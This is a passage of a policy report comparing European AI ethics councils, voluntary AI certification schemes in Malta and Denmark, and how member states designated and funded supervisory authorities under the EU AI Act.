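In spring 2025, the Danish government proposed giving PET, the police intelligence service, extensive powers of automated analysis. The consultation period was so short that the data ethics council, Dataetisk Råd, decided not to comment on the bill's content and asked only for an assessment of its ethical consequences. In May, Dataetisk Råd (2025) told parliament that no such assessment appeared to exist and that the bill was being rushed through. The council then carried out its own assessment, *Dataetisk konsekvensvurdering af lovforslag om Politiets Efterretningstjeneste (PET)* (2025), dated 19 June, which found serious ethical problems.

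That December, the government consulted on a bill about AI in the care of older people. The council was not on the consultation list, although it had published its report on AI in health and welfare that same year. It noted the omission and sent in comments anyway (Dataetisk Råd, 2025). A member of parliament had already asked in October 2023 about another bill that had not gone to the council. The climate and energy ministry replied that the council had not previously been on the responsible agency's list (Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet, 2023).

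Denmark's 2018 expert group has a better record. It recommended a data ethics toolbox for companies, a label, and a requirement that companies declare their data ethics policy. The toolbox appeared in December 2019, according to the Joint Research Centre, and Denmark also has the label and the reporting law. The group shouldn't get all the credit, since the government had announced the council weeks before the group's report, and ministers may have asked for advice they already meant to follow.

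### Spain's three advisory bodies

The Spanish government created its first AI advisory council in July 2020, before it had finished its AI strategy. Ministerio de Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital's *Orden ETD/670/2020* (2020) provided for 10 to 20 experts with two-year terms and at least two meetings a year. The council was only partly an ethics committee, since its main task was to advise on AI policy, though its subjects included fundamental rights and discrimination. The order granted the council full autonomy but made the minister its chair. The drafters probably adapted an older text, because the article on the council's tasks calls it the advisory council for economic affairs.

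Council members receive no pay, and ministry officials run the secretariat. The order's financial neutrality clause bars new public spending, including on staff, except for travel and meals. This may explain why Spain's detailed 2021 cost table had no line for the council.

The council did gain some influence over a body with legal powers. ESMARTCITY (2023) reported that in December 2023 the council helped choose the computer scientist Nuria Oliver for the governing board of AESIA, the new AI supervisor.

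Half a year later, the government added a second, international council. *Orden TDF/619/2024* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024) repeats much of the earlier order, including the spending rule and the provision that members are unpaid. The new council has five to 12 members besides an outside chair. Members serve one-year terms and must meet at least once a year. The order doesn't mention the 2020 council, so that council was not dissolved by it.

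The members first met on 20 and 21 June 2024, two days after the minister signed the order (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2024). Eleven members met again in May 2025 to discuss technological sovereignty, transparent algorithms, EU regulation and competitiveness (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025). Neither order obliges the ministry to publish the advice it receives, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of it changed a policy.

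A third body followed in April 2026, when AESIA presented an "ideas laboratory" with an advisory committee. The committee has up to 38 ordinary seats for academics, officials, companies and social groups such as trade unions (La Moncloa, 2026). Members serve for one year and can write short analyses on any topic, but the laboratory's management has the final say on these. That management includes the state secretary for AI and AESIA's director general (La Moncloa, *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA*, 2026). An analysis criticising AESIA would therefore need approval from the people who run the agency.

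### Belgium's narrower committee

Belgium created a committee five years after the coalition recommended one. In September 2021, the member of parliament Verduyckt proposed one in a resolution, *Proposition de résolution demandant la création d'un Comité consultatif belge d'éthique* (2021). According to the telecoms regulator BIPT (2022), the proposed committee would be independent, advise the government and parliament on AI in general, and inform the public about ethical problems.

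In July 2023, the Belgian cabinet approved a draft royal decree for a more limited committee inside BOSA, the federal ministry that supports the rest of the administration. According to SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Création d'un comité consultatif d'éthique des données et de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), the committee would give non-binding advice on AI that the federal administration uses. Ministers and federal services could ask for an opinion, and the committee could also act on its own initiative. The announcement doesn't mention requests from parliament, a budget or the number of members.

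The committee was formed in May 2024, and the OECD calls it independent. Because its remit is limited to the state's own systems, it can get to know them well, and officials can act on its advice without a new law. But one of the cabinet's three stated aims was to signal to citizens that the administration sets a good example, and the committee could do that without changing any of those systems.

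### Luxembourg's panel and Malta's missing committee

Luxembourg's government had promised a committee of experts in fields from law and ethics to science and sociology, according to Invest in Luxembourg. The team it set up consisted of lawyers specialising in data and technology, who assessed the finalists in AI4Gov, a call for public-sector AI projects. The government web page *AI ethics committee*, from Innovative Initiatives, describes this team as the "seed" of a committee that would grow and diversify.

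There is little sign that Luxembourg set up the ethics committee it announced. Officials were still discussing a committee in April 2021, according to Delano. The OECD's later review of Luxembourg, based on a 2024 survey, lists dozens of AI and data initiatives but no ethics committee. The OECD also notes that the country has no overall budget line for its AI strategy. The existing National Ethics Commission is still active on other subjects, and Chronicle.lu (2026) reported its opinion on assisted reproduction and surrogacy in August 2026. Officials had considered adding an AI division to that commission, so the idea may have stalled there.

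A web search found no page about the ethics committee that Malta announced, but the committee may still have met, because small advisory groups often leave few traces. Malta has a newer AI Governance Council, but its task is to coordinate the use of AI across government, according to GovInsider's *Malta forms AI Governance Council to put people at the centre*. Ethics is also on the agenda of a parliamentary committee, and for the first half of 2026 the Parliament of Malta planned an expert round table and a memo on the ethical, legal and social effects of AI.

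### A French pilot and a German deadline

France and Germany, which were not among the five, tried two other approaches. The French government started its national digital ethics committee as a pilot in December 2019, under the health ethics committee that Villani had recommended as a model. The pilot committee published opinions on subjects such as chatbots and driverless cars, and the government made it permanent in 2024.

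Germany's Data Ethics Commission had about a year to work and delivered its final report in October 2019. It proposed sorting algorithmic systems into five levels of risk, with no special rules for the lowest and a ban for the highest. The European Commission cited this proposal in its White Paper four months later, and the AI Act also sorts systems by risk. The German experts gave legislators a detailed scheme at the right time, but they can't take sole credit for the Act's approach, since EU product law had long set stricter rules for more dangerous goods and the White Paper itself suggested a simpler division.

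### Did better-funded committees do better?

| Body | Founding act | Members | Staff and money | Latest evidence of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2019 | Terms of reference | 12, later 16 | Ethics centre's staff, own account | Work programme for 2026 |
| Spain, 2020 | Ministerial order | 10–20, unpaid | Ministry staff, no new staff spending | Choice of a board member, 2023 |
| Spain, 2024 | Ministerial order | 5–12 and a chair, unpaid | Ministry staff, no new staff spending | Second meeting, 2025 |
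| Belgium, 2024 | Royal decree, approved in draft in 2023 | Not in the announcement | Part of a federal ministry | Establishment, 2024 |
| Luxembourg | None found | A team of lawyers | No overall AI budget line | Assessment of AI4Gov projects |
| Malta | None found | Unknown | Unknown | None found |

The table is consistent with the idea that funding helps committees publish. Denmark's council has staff and funding, and it published more in 2025 than the available records show for the others over their whole existence. Writing four reports in a year requires people to do research between meetings, and unpaid experts who meet once or twice a year could hardly do that alone.

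However, the Danish council had already lasted almost three years with a secretariat shared by three ministries, so the centre's support can't explain its early survival. Denmark also had three decades of experience running a national ethics council. Ministers may also fund committees they already find useful, in which case the funding is as much a result of success as a cause. Only one council was clearly funded, and many of the handful of others are poorly documented, so nobody can separate these explanations.

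Whether a committee survived is also a doubtful measure of its success. The German commission and the Danish expert group each worked for about a year or less, yet their proposals are easier to find in later law and policy than those of the permanent Danish council. Temporary groups had an advantage because governments created them shortly before making decisions, whereas a permanent council also has to advise ministers who did not ask for its opinion.

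### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of such committees argue that advisory ethics can delay or replace binding rules. A government under pressure to regulate can point to its committee, and companies may welcome principles that no court will enforce. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, called the group's guidelines "ethics washing" in 2019. He had worked on a list of uses that Europe should rule out, and objected that the final text no longer presented them as non-negotiable.

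In an article whose abstract appears in *Data Ethics* on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2019), Gry Hasselbalch observes general uncertainty about the role and function of Europe's data ethics initiatives and aims to show the power relations behind them. Such uncertainty can make it hard to judge when a committee has failed.

Defenders reply that committees cost little, bring in outside knowledge and help prepare legislation. Villani made part of this case in 2018 in the chapter published by AI for Humanity, where he argued that a committee would combine expertise with independence from special interests, and that its opinions could guide researchers and companies. He cited a German commission on driverless cars, whose 2017 report gave guidelines for programming them.

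The histories give little support to the claim that committees replaced law. After publishing its ethics guidelines, the EU adopted the AI Act, which bans social scoring, one of the uses on Metzinger's list. Denmark's reporting law took effect less than two years after the country's council got its first members, though it only requires large companies to describe their data ethics and sets no rules for what those ethics should be.

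The EU's voluntary guidelines may have delayed legislation. Two years passed between the guidelines and the proposed AI Act, and the Commission spent part of that time waiting to see whether voluntary principles would work, though it might have needed much of the time anyway to consult and draft. The later postponement of the high-risk rules had other causes, such as late standards.

Defenders of the committees are right that they are inexpensive, at least in Spain, where a council costs little more than travel, meals and some officials' time. They are also right that experts can prepare legislation, as the German commission and the Danish expert group did. Their argument about the committees' knowledge is weaker because it assumes that somebody uses that knowledge. The Danish council had staff, an account and a new report on AI in welfare when the government drafted its bill on AI in elder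 care, but it was not on the consultation list. What would have put it there was not a larger budget but a rule that every bill on data or AI must go to the council, which would have cost almost nothing.

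## What became of the certification programmes

Like Denmark's data ethics council, voluntary certification has the weakness that nobody has to use it. Malta and Denmark nevertheless built schemes that took applicants. Malta's authority has since turned mostly to other work, and it is unclear how many AI systems it certified. The Danish seal certifies companies, and only a small part of it concerns AI.

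### Malta's certificate and its auditors

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) was set up in 2018 to certify "innovative technology arrangements", a legal category that at first meant blockchains and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically). *AI Certification Programme* describes how the authority extended this scheme to AI systems when the government wanted a certificate for AI, in support of the country's Ethical AI Framework. This was sensible for a small country because the legal basis and a procedure for registering auditors already existed.

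Under the programme, service providers, including private firms that want to work as "systems auditors", apply to MDIA for registration, while owners of AI systems apply for certification. A registered auditor examines each system, and MDIA decides whether to certify it. The owner presumably pays the auditor, but a web search found no fee schedule or example of an auditor's bill.

There were few auditors. The MDIA news page *Malta's National AI Strategy ranked 10th best amongst 54 countries* lists the accreditation of the first auditors as a world first, and later that of Fact Technologies Ltd as the fifth. Both items appear among news about blockchain, so these firms may have qualified mainly to audit blockchain systems, and checking whether a smart contract pays out correctly is quite different from checking whether a program treats women fairly.

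It is also unclear how far the certificate covers the ethical qualities that the strategy promised. MDIA says on its website that the purpose of its certification is to check that a technology "is doing what it is meant to do", so a program designed to favour young applicants could pass.

Kenneth Brincat, the authority's chief executive, acknowledged to Camilleri Clarke in *Malta at the forefront of technology certification* that certification was not mandatory, but said EU policy might change this. MaltaCEOs.mt's promotional article *How MDIA’s certification can give you peace of mind about your technology* presents certification as an option for developers who want to offer their users extra assurances.

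### How many AI systems did Malta certify?

MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 gives the number of digital skills bootcamps (23) and the hours that employees worked from home (4,190), but not the number of AI systems certified. A web search found no count for other years, though an earlier annual report may contain one. MDIA may have certified some systems, but it would probably have mentioned a large number, six years after the government announced the world's first national certification programme.

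Its other figures suggest modest demand. In 2025, nine people applied for recognition as technical experts, in fields from AI to blockchain. Six were renewing, two were new and MDIA rejected one. The technology sandbox had ten active applications, although the categories in the report add up to 15, perhaps because some applications moved from one to another during the year. The sandbox covers several technologies, so not all ten were for AI.

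MDIA grew from 32 employees to 44 in 2025, so any lack of applicants did not come from a shrinking authority. About 16 of the 44 had technical or specialised roles, and staff made up 59% of its recurrent spending. It also devoted €2.5 million to AI. A chart of its spending on AI and connected devices has categories for funding schemes, professional fees, information services, events and other costs, but none for certification.

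Besides its certification work, MDIA bought the country's first high-performance computer for €1.5 million, worked on a digital identity wallet, handled EU rules on cybersecurity and data sharing, and ran robotics sessions at summer schools. Its chairperson writes that the authority originally focused on certification and now has a broader and more strategic position.

MDIA has replaced voluntary certification for blockchain with a "Technology Assessment Recognition Framework". It also reviewed the wider scheme, which includes AI, and consulted on a more risk-based approach. An entry in the OECD's *Global AI Initiative Database* now describes MDIA as providing "voluntary recognition" for technologies and service providers, so the AI certificate has probably become one of several forms of recognition.

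The AI Act later gave the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) powers it never had as a certifier. Under the Government of Malta's *LN226 of 2025* (2025), MDIA is a market surveillance authority and the notifying authority, and is solely responsible for the national AI sandbox. It must coordinate with the financial regulator when a bank or insurer uses a high-risk system. The data protection commissioner supervises AI in law enforcement.

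The certification programme may have helped here, since MDIA had spent years registering auditors and judging technical evidence. But its combination of roles is awkward, because MDIA calls itself both the regulator and the promoter of innovative technology, and it might one day have to investigate a system it had recognised. According to the OECD, MDIA also oversees the implementation of Malta's AI strategy, so it monitors progress on its own programme.

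### A Danish seal for companies

The Danish seal, D-mærket, grew out of two ideas for a label. *En mærkningsordning for it-sikkerhed*, from the business council Virksomhedsrådet for IT-sikkerhed, recommended a voluntary label, mainly for small and medium-sized companies, to signal protection against the most common security incidents. The government's data ethics experts had also wanted a label, and the Danish Business Authority asked the consultancy /KL.7 to design one that covered both IT security and data ethics.

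The design took four weeks. According to /KL.7's *Afrapportering fra sprintforløb til udvikling af prototype for ny datamærkningsordning* (2019), the consultants asked 36 experts in responsible data use and 20 in IT security to rate possible criteria in a survey. The consultants dropped criteria that the EU's privacy law largely covered or that scored below "important", merged overlapping ones and, after workshops, arrived at eight.

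The seal had no budget line in 2019, but it received money from outside the government. In October of that year, the Danish Industry Foundation granted DKK 18 million (about €2.4 million) for further work on it, according to the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *New seal for IT-security and responsible data use is in its way* (2019). The grant equalled 30% of the DKK 60 million earmarked for the whole Danish AI strategy. Invest in Denmark, an official investment agency, still presented the seal as a key part of that strategy in *Denmark is launching new labelling program for IT*.

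Three business associations and the Danish Consumer Council founded the scheme, which opened to companies in September 2021. DataEthics.eu's *Danish Labeling Program for Digital Accountability* lists the final eight criteria, which include staff awareness, technical security, demands on suppliers and data ethics. Only one is specifically about "reliable algorithms & AI". The number a company must meet depends on its size, business model, use of data and effect on people, according to an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

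One of the first holders of the Danish seal was Vissevasse, a small company that sells posters, cards and games online. Its managers found the process useful for data security, and the seal was partly intended for such shops. But the company's seal is hardly proof that an AI system was developed ethically, which is how Van Roy and colleagues describe the certificates that several states were introducing. Even with an exact count of Danish seals, nobody would know how many AI systems an assessor had looked at.

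*Denmark launches seal of approval for tech* (Information Age) reports that more than 50 companies were going through certification at the launch. A search found no other count. The end date of the foundation's funding is also unclear. The seal apparently still existed in April 2026, when the Danish company SecureFirst described how to obtain it in *What is the D-mark?* (2026). That is weak evidence, because SecureFirst sells the kind of staff training that applicants need. The article promotes the seal as preparation for NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, and doesn't mention AI.

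### Germany and the seals under consideration

Less is known about Germany's quality seal and the seals that Italy, Lithuania and Czechia were considering. An earlier German seal, EuroPriSe, covers privacy. Spain went further than Italy, Lithuania and Czechia and awarded contracts for its seal. However, its supervisory agency, AESIA, later got the similar task of helping makers of lower-risk systems, and may have taken over the seal's purpose.

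| Country | Founder | Funding | Certificates | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | State authority | €2.5m for all its AI work in 2025 | No count in the 2025 annual report | Voluntary recognition, 2025 |
| Denmark | Three business associations and the consumer council | DKK 18m from a foundation, end date unclear | Over 50 companies applying in 2021 | Apparently open, 2026 |
| Germany | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Adopted by 2021 |
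| Spain | Government | €2.6m planned, from EU money available until 2026 | Unclear | Contracts awarded by 2023 |
| Italy, Lithuania | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Under consideration, 2021 |
| Czechia | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Plans for cybersecurity only, 2022 |

Poland's government wanted countries to recognise each other's AI certifications. This would have been hard even between the two best-documented schemes, Malta's and Denmark's, because a certificate for a system is not equivalent to a seal for a company.

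### A seal beside the AI Act

To get the Danish seal, a company that sells, for example, a program for ranking job applicants has to show that it manages data responsibly. In /KL.7's prototype, a company that works with a lot of data would describe its procedure for avoiding biased decisions, and the seal's secretariat would review the description. Each year the secretariat would also ask companies with warning signs, such as unrepresentative data, to document what they had done about them, but neither check would require anyone to run a company's program.

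The AI Act's conformity assessment applies to the ranking program itself, and a Danish seal or Maltese certificate doesn't replace that assessment. *Danmarks nye mærkningsordning for it-sikkerhed og ansvarlig dataanvendelse* (Jensen, 2021), a presentation by the seal's director, describes the Danish scheme as voluntary, driven by demand and aimed at companies rather than specific products.

The law can still require less outside scrutiny than a good voluntary scheme. It lets providers of recruitment software assess their own products, so voluntary certification might be the only outside check before a customer buys one. This is a better reason to keep voluntary certification than the ethical language in the strategies, and it applies to high-risk systems as well as the lower-risk ones that Spain had in mind.

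Certification works only if the outside certifier is independent and tests something. Malta's scheme, which had registered auditors, was closer to this than Denmark's. DataEthics.eu acknowledges that the Danish seal doesn't rest on independent external audits, which it says are often a precondition for trust. It regards the secretariat's assessments and annual checks as "a very good beginning". Its representative had helped to design three of the criteria, which makes the admission somewhat more credible.

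No scheme is known to have closed because of the Act. Malta's authority became a supervisor and made its certificate one service among many. Spain narrowed its seal while the Act was still a draft. It is unclear whether the Danish organisers changed their AI criterion.

### What companies would pay

A certification scheme needs criteria, assessors who can apply them, and customers who care about the result. The criteria are the easy part, as four weeks of work in Denmark produced a usable draft. Start-up money can pay assessors for a while, but it can't make customers ask for the certificate. Without that demand, companies have little reason to keep paying for certification once the grant runs out.

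Fees could replace the grant. Many certifiers are funded by fees, and the European Medicines Agency gets most of its income that way. /KL.7 tested the idea by asking Danish companies what they would pay, so its report is the best evidence available on the economics of such a seal.

| Type of company | Price range, DKK | What the price depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Small businesses, such as hairdressers | 0–10,000 | It must not feel like wasted money |
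| Large traditional companies | 5,000–20,000 | A real competitive advantage |
| Tech start-ups | 30,000–50,000 | A credible organisation and more than self-checks |
| Large digital companies | No figure | How far the seal sets them apart |

The top line overstates what small businesses would pay, because /KL.7 concludes elsewhere that their willingness to pay was close to zero. Car mechanics and hairdressers struggled to see what the seal would do for them. The range for start-ups is even less reliable. In the interviews, both large traditional companies and start-ups mentioned DKK 5,000–20,000. The higher range came from one company, which would pay it only if the seal were sufficient proof of security, even for foreign customers, so that the company no longer had to show compliance with the international standard ISO 27001.

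Large digital companies did not object to the price of the seal, provided it gave them a real advantage. They doubted it would, because it was aimed at the Danish market and did not take precedence over international standards.

An illustrative calculation shows what these prices could support. Suppose that the secretariat has five employees, each costing €62,400 a year, with the same amount again for overheads, as in the earlier example of a supervisor:

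5 × €62,400 × 2 = €624,000, or about DKK 4.65 million a year

The foundation's DKK 18 million would pay for such a secretariat for a little under four years, and almost two years passed between the grant and the launch. Once the grant ran out, fees would have to cover the cost. Assuming each employee works 200 days a year and only assesses companies, whether they could do so depends heavily on the size of the fee.

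| Annual fee, DKK | Companies needed | Working days for each company |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | About 930 | 1.1 |
| 20,000 | About 233 | 4.3 |
| 50,000 | About 93 | 10.7 |

The fee argument only partly meets this test. Ninety-three companies is not an unrealistic number, since more than 50 had applied by the launch. But those 50 would bring in DKK 2.5 million at the highest fee, about half of what the secretariat needs, and DKK 250,000 at the lowest. The calculation also assumes that companies would pay every year, but /KL.7 doesn't specify whether it meant a yearly fee.

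A low fee fills the gap by attracting more companies, but leaves about a day to check each one. That may be enough for a small business such as a hairdresser. In the prototype, the smallest businesses would upload a list of suppliers and state that they had assessed the risks. The secretariat would then judge from the suppliers' names whether there was reason for doubt, with spot checks once a year.

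DKK 50,000, about €6,700, is far too little to audit an AI system. It would buy some 22 hours at the €300 an hour that the European Commission's study assumed for a notified body, and the same study estimated 49 hours for an average AI system. Danish companies were willing to pay more for a seal backed by official audits, but even the most willing company would have covered less than half the cost of such an audit.

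/KL.7 identified this dilemma. Strict requirements would set certified companies apart but deter many others, while lenient ones would attract companies but make the seal less valuable. Most of the people it consulted favoured starting with lenient criteria and tightening them later, but companies that joined on easy terms may then leave.

### Who has to ask for the certificate?

Demand for certification can come from somebody other than the certifier. The medicines agency can fund itself through fees because a company can't sell a new medicine without its approval. ISO 27001 is voluntary, but one of the start-ups in the Danish interviews had to satisfy customers who asked for it.

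Consumer demand for certification was uncertain. /KL.7 found consumers willing to pay extra for services from digitally responsible companies, but noted that their interest was not yet as clear as hoped. People's answers in a test of a new label are also a poor predictor of which web shop they will use.

Denmark's experience with another voluntary tool suggests that price matters as well. *Pioneering Responsible Technology Development*, from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that more than 1,500 companies registered for the government's Climate Compass within six months. The Compass is an online calculator that estimates a company's carbon emissions without requiring an inspection. The comparison is loose, but it fits what the hairdressers and mechanics told /KL.7, which was that companies readily try something easy but hesitate when they have to prove something and pay for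 it.

Public buyers could create demand more directly by requiring a certificate in tenders or giving extra points for one. The seal's organisers seem to have understood this. In a declaration of support for a Danish cybersecurity pact, D-mærket promised to work for a firm partnership between the public and private sectors and for wider use of the seal. SecureFirst claims that the seal can be crucial in public contracts, but names no contract that required it.

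Requiring certification in public tenders would cost a government very little compared with a grant. The rule would need care, since a small company with a safe product might lose a contract because it could not afford a certificate. Still, a ministry that buys AI for job centres or hospitals has to check the product somehow, and requiring an independent test would give certifiers paying customers, which a start-up grant cannot do.

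## National laws applying the AI Act and the money attached to them

For the AI Act to be supervised, national governments have to name authorities, give them legal powers and fund them. By June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had named both kinds of authority the Act requires. Denmark was one of the nine, but two months later nobody there was responsible for checking whether companies labelled deepfakes.

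### What Article 70 requires

Article 70 of the Act requires each state to name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, and to choose one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. One body may hold several of these roles, as long as it works independently and impartially.

States must also give their authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources". Each authority must have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and risks to health and safety, as well as knowledge of the relevant standards and laws. Governments must reassess these needs every year, but the article sets no minimum budget or number of posts, so each government is the first to judge whether its own funding is adequate.

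Every two years, each member state must report to the Commission on its authorities' money and staff and assess whether they are adequate. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025 and the next are due in August 2027. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where member states' representatives can discuss them and make recommendations. Article 70 requires the Commission to publish the list of contact points, but not the resource reports. Unless a government or the Commission releases a report, outsiders have to work from national budget papers.

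The Digital Omnibus left all of this in place. The European Commission's *Article 70* page marks only one paragraph as amended in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the one on advice that authorities may give to companies. Legislators added small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger than small and medium-sized firms, to the companies that should benefit most from this advice. This slightly widens the group that may expect help but does not change the rule on resources. Because advice is optional, an overstretched authority can offer less of it.

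### Nine states out of 27

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the AI Act. A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule. Many had not announced their choice or had not yet put it into law.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a widely used website on the Act, checked again on 17 June 2026 which authorities member states had named. It classed nine states as "clear" because they had named both a notifying and a market surveillance authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve more, including Germany, France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither authority.

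All nine countries except Italy are small or medium-sized, and together the nine have only about a fifth of the EU's population. The number of countries may well have risen since June. Poland's lower house had passed a bill that month, and the upper house was due to consider it. Germany's cabinet had adopted a draft in February, but both chambers still had to approve it.

All 27 states, by contrast, had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen. This was much easier because those bodies already have their own mandates, and the Act mainly gives them the right to see documents about high-risk systems. A market surveillance authority usually needs a new national law to give it powers to inspect and punish.

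The Commission's list is a poor guide to which states have named their authorities. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page gave a contact point for only eight states, and marked three of those as awaiting a final national decision. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta were blank, although all four are among the nine. Slovenia was still marked as pending five months after its law had taken effect. Latvia was not marked as pending, although the Future of Life Institute knew only of a ministry report recommending the body listed. The blanks therefore partly reflect slow paperwork. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that has named no authority, but it would first have to establish which of the blank entries belong to such states.

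### Seventy-two authorities or two thousand?

The most recent mapping is *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), from the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre for digital technology. It covers the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and counts 72 bodies with duties under the Act. In 20 of the 30 countries (67%), existing authorities share supervision under a coordinating body. In eight (26.7%), one main authority does most of the supervision, and two (6.6%) have no defined arrangement.

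These figures include planned authorities as well as working ones. The eight countries with a main authority are Austria, Belgium, Estonia, Germany, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and Spain. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Malta had named both kinds of authority by June, and Austria, Belgium and Estonia had named neither.

Some of the classifications are also doubtful. The Dutch government's draft law of April 2026 divides supervision among ten sectoral authorities, so the Netherlands belongs with the countries that share it. Cyprus has one commissioner for every role but is missing from the eight. Swapping the two would not change the percentages, and the broad finding that most countries prefer to share supervision is probably right. In March 2025, most member states told a meeting of the EU's AI committee that they planned to use existing authorities, according to *L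 154* (2025), a reply to parliament from the Danish digital ministry (Digitaliseringsministeriet).

The total of 72 is much less reliable. Only 41 of the bodies are market surveillance authorities, and Ireland alone has designated 15. That would leave only 26 for the other 29 countries, so the database evidently omits many sectoral authorities.

The law firm CMS arrives at a far higher number in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Its count includes every authority that checks a regulated type of product, from lifts to toys, because such products may contain AI. The Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira are among them. Most of these bodies were supervising products long before the AI Act, and their presence on the Commission's list of authorities doesn't show that anyone has given them a task, a budget or an expert for AI. CMS nevertheless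 takes the list as proof that the member states met the deadline.

The shorter list is useful for finding whom to contact about the AI Act in a given country, while the longer one shows roughly how many offices may eventually have to deal with an AI system. Neither ADAPT's published figures nor the Future of Life Institute's country table covers staff or budgets.

### Denmark's supervisor for part of the Act

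Denmark's parliament passed its law early, in May 2025, and the law took effect on 2 August, the day of the deadline. Yet Denmark had not named a national supervisor by August 2026, according to the summary of a news agency report in the newspaper B.T., *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

Denmark's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (Folketinget, 2025) names three authorities but limits their market surveillance to banned practices. This limit was already planned when the digital minister introduced the bill. Her *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Stage Olsen, 2025) described the bill's purpose as creating a framework for supervising prohibited AI.

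| Part of the AI Act | Supervisor under the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Five bans, including manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition at work | Agency for Digital Government |
| Two bans, on predicting crime from profiles and on sorting people by biometric data | Data protection authority |
| Banned practices in the administrative work of the courts | Court Administration |
| Approval of notified bodies | Agency for Digital Government |
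| Transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes | None |
| Duties for high-risk systems | None |

In September 2025, the agency consulted on a draft of a second law, which would replace the first and also cover high-risk systems and transparency, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025). It was to take effect on 2 August 2026, when the transparency rules began to apply. The government introduced the bill, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. In August, the ministry said it expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

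Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's data ethics council, told the news agency that people who find an unlabelled deepfake have no real way to complain. The industry association DI Digital also objected, because companies had to follow rules that no authority could advise them on. The lack of a supervisor for high-risk systems matters less for now, since the Omnibus has postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

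The 2025 law also lists the bans one by one, so it names no supervisor for the ban that the Omnibus added on AI systems that make intimate images without consent. Unless the Danish parliament has amended the list, the law has the same gap for this ban as for deepfakes.

Where the law does apply, it lets the authorities enter business premises without a court order, test an AI system on the spot, bring in independent experts and temporarily ban a system that may be dangerous. In September 2026 Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections, including in the telemarketing industry. In terms of the four stages, Danish supervision of the bans was operating, while supervision of the transparency rules was only announced.

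### A free law and a bill for DKK 20 million

In May 2024, two days after the EU adopted the AI Act, a member of the Danish parliament asked how much money and how many full-time staff supervision under the Act would get. The ministry had no figure yet and replied that work on applying the Act had only just begun (Digitaliseringsministeriet, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen*, 2024).

The bill of February 2025 stated that there would be no financial consequences for the state. When asked in April how the government would pay for supervision, the minister replied that it would set aside money that year (Stage, 2025, *L 154*). The minister had no estimate of how many cases the authorities would receive in their first two years.

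Another member, Dina Raabjerg, pointed out that a bill without costs did not fit with a promise to find money. Stage (2025) replied in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Dina Raabjerg* that there was no contradiction, because the bill itself cost nothing. The duty to supervise came from the EU regulation, and the Danish bill only added details such as the names of the authorities and the penalties.

This is defensible as bookkeeping, since a financial statement normally covers only what a bill adds, but it would allow every government in the EU to describe its national AI law as free. The Danish ministry used the same argument for its second bill, which it expected to have no financial effect on municipalities and regions, according to a consultation response by Danske Regioner, the association of Danish regions. Regions run the hospitals, so they will have to comply with the Act when they use AI for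 diagnosis, whichever law the obligation comes from.

In a separate document dated the same day as the minister's answer to Raabjerg, the Digitaliseringsministeriet asked parliament's finance committee for DKK 20 million (about €2.7 million) to enforce the AI Act and the Data Act, an EU law on sharing data from connected products (*Aktstykke nr. 212*, 2025). The money came from the government's general reserve and covered 2025 only.

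| Recipient | Pay, DKK million | Other costs, DKK million |
|---|---|---|
| Agency for Digital Government | 5.7 | 12.3 |
| Data protection authority | – | 2.0 |

The DKK 5.7 million for pay would employ about 12 people at the €62,400 a year used in the European Commission's cost study, and fewer if Danish specialists earn more. The ministry explained that the sum continued a similar amount in the 2024 budget, so the number of state employees would not rise. Twelve is within the range of 1 to 25 staff that the Commission had expected each state to need for the AI Act alone, but it is hardly generous, because these staff had two laws to enforce and Denmark was also setting up its supervision.

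Most of the money was for other things. According to *Svar på spørgsmål fra Sigurd Agersnap* (Stage, 2025), the DKK 12.3 million would pay for guidance, public information, work at EU level, outside lawyers in court cases, and two IT systems, one for complaints and one for reports of serious incidents. Some of these are one-off costs, so the agency might be able to move money to staff in later years.

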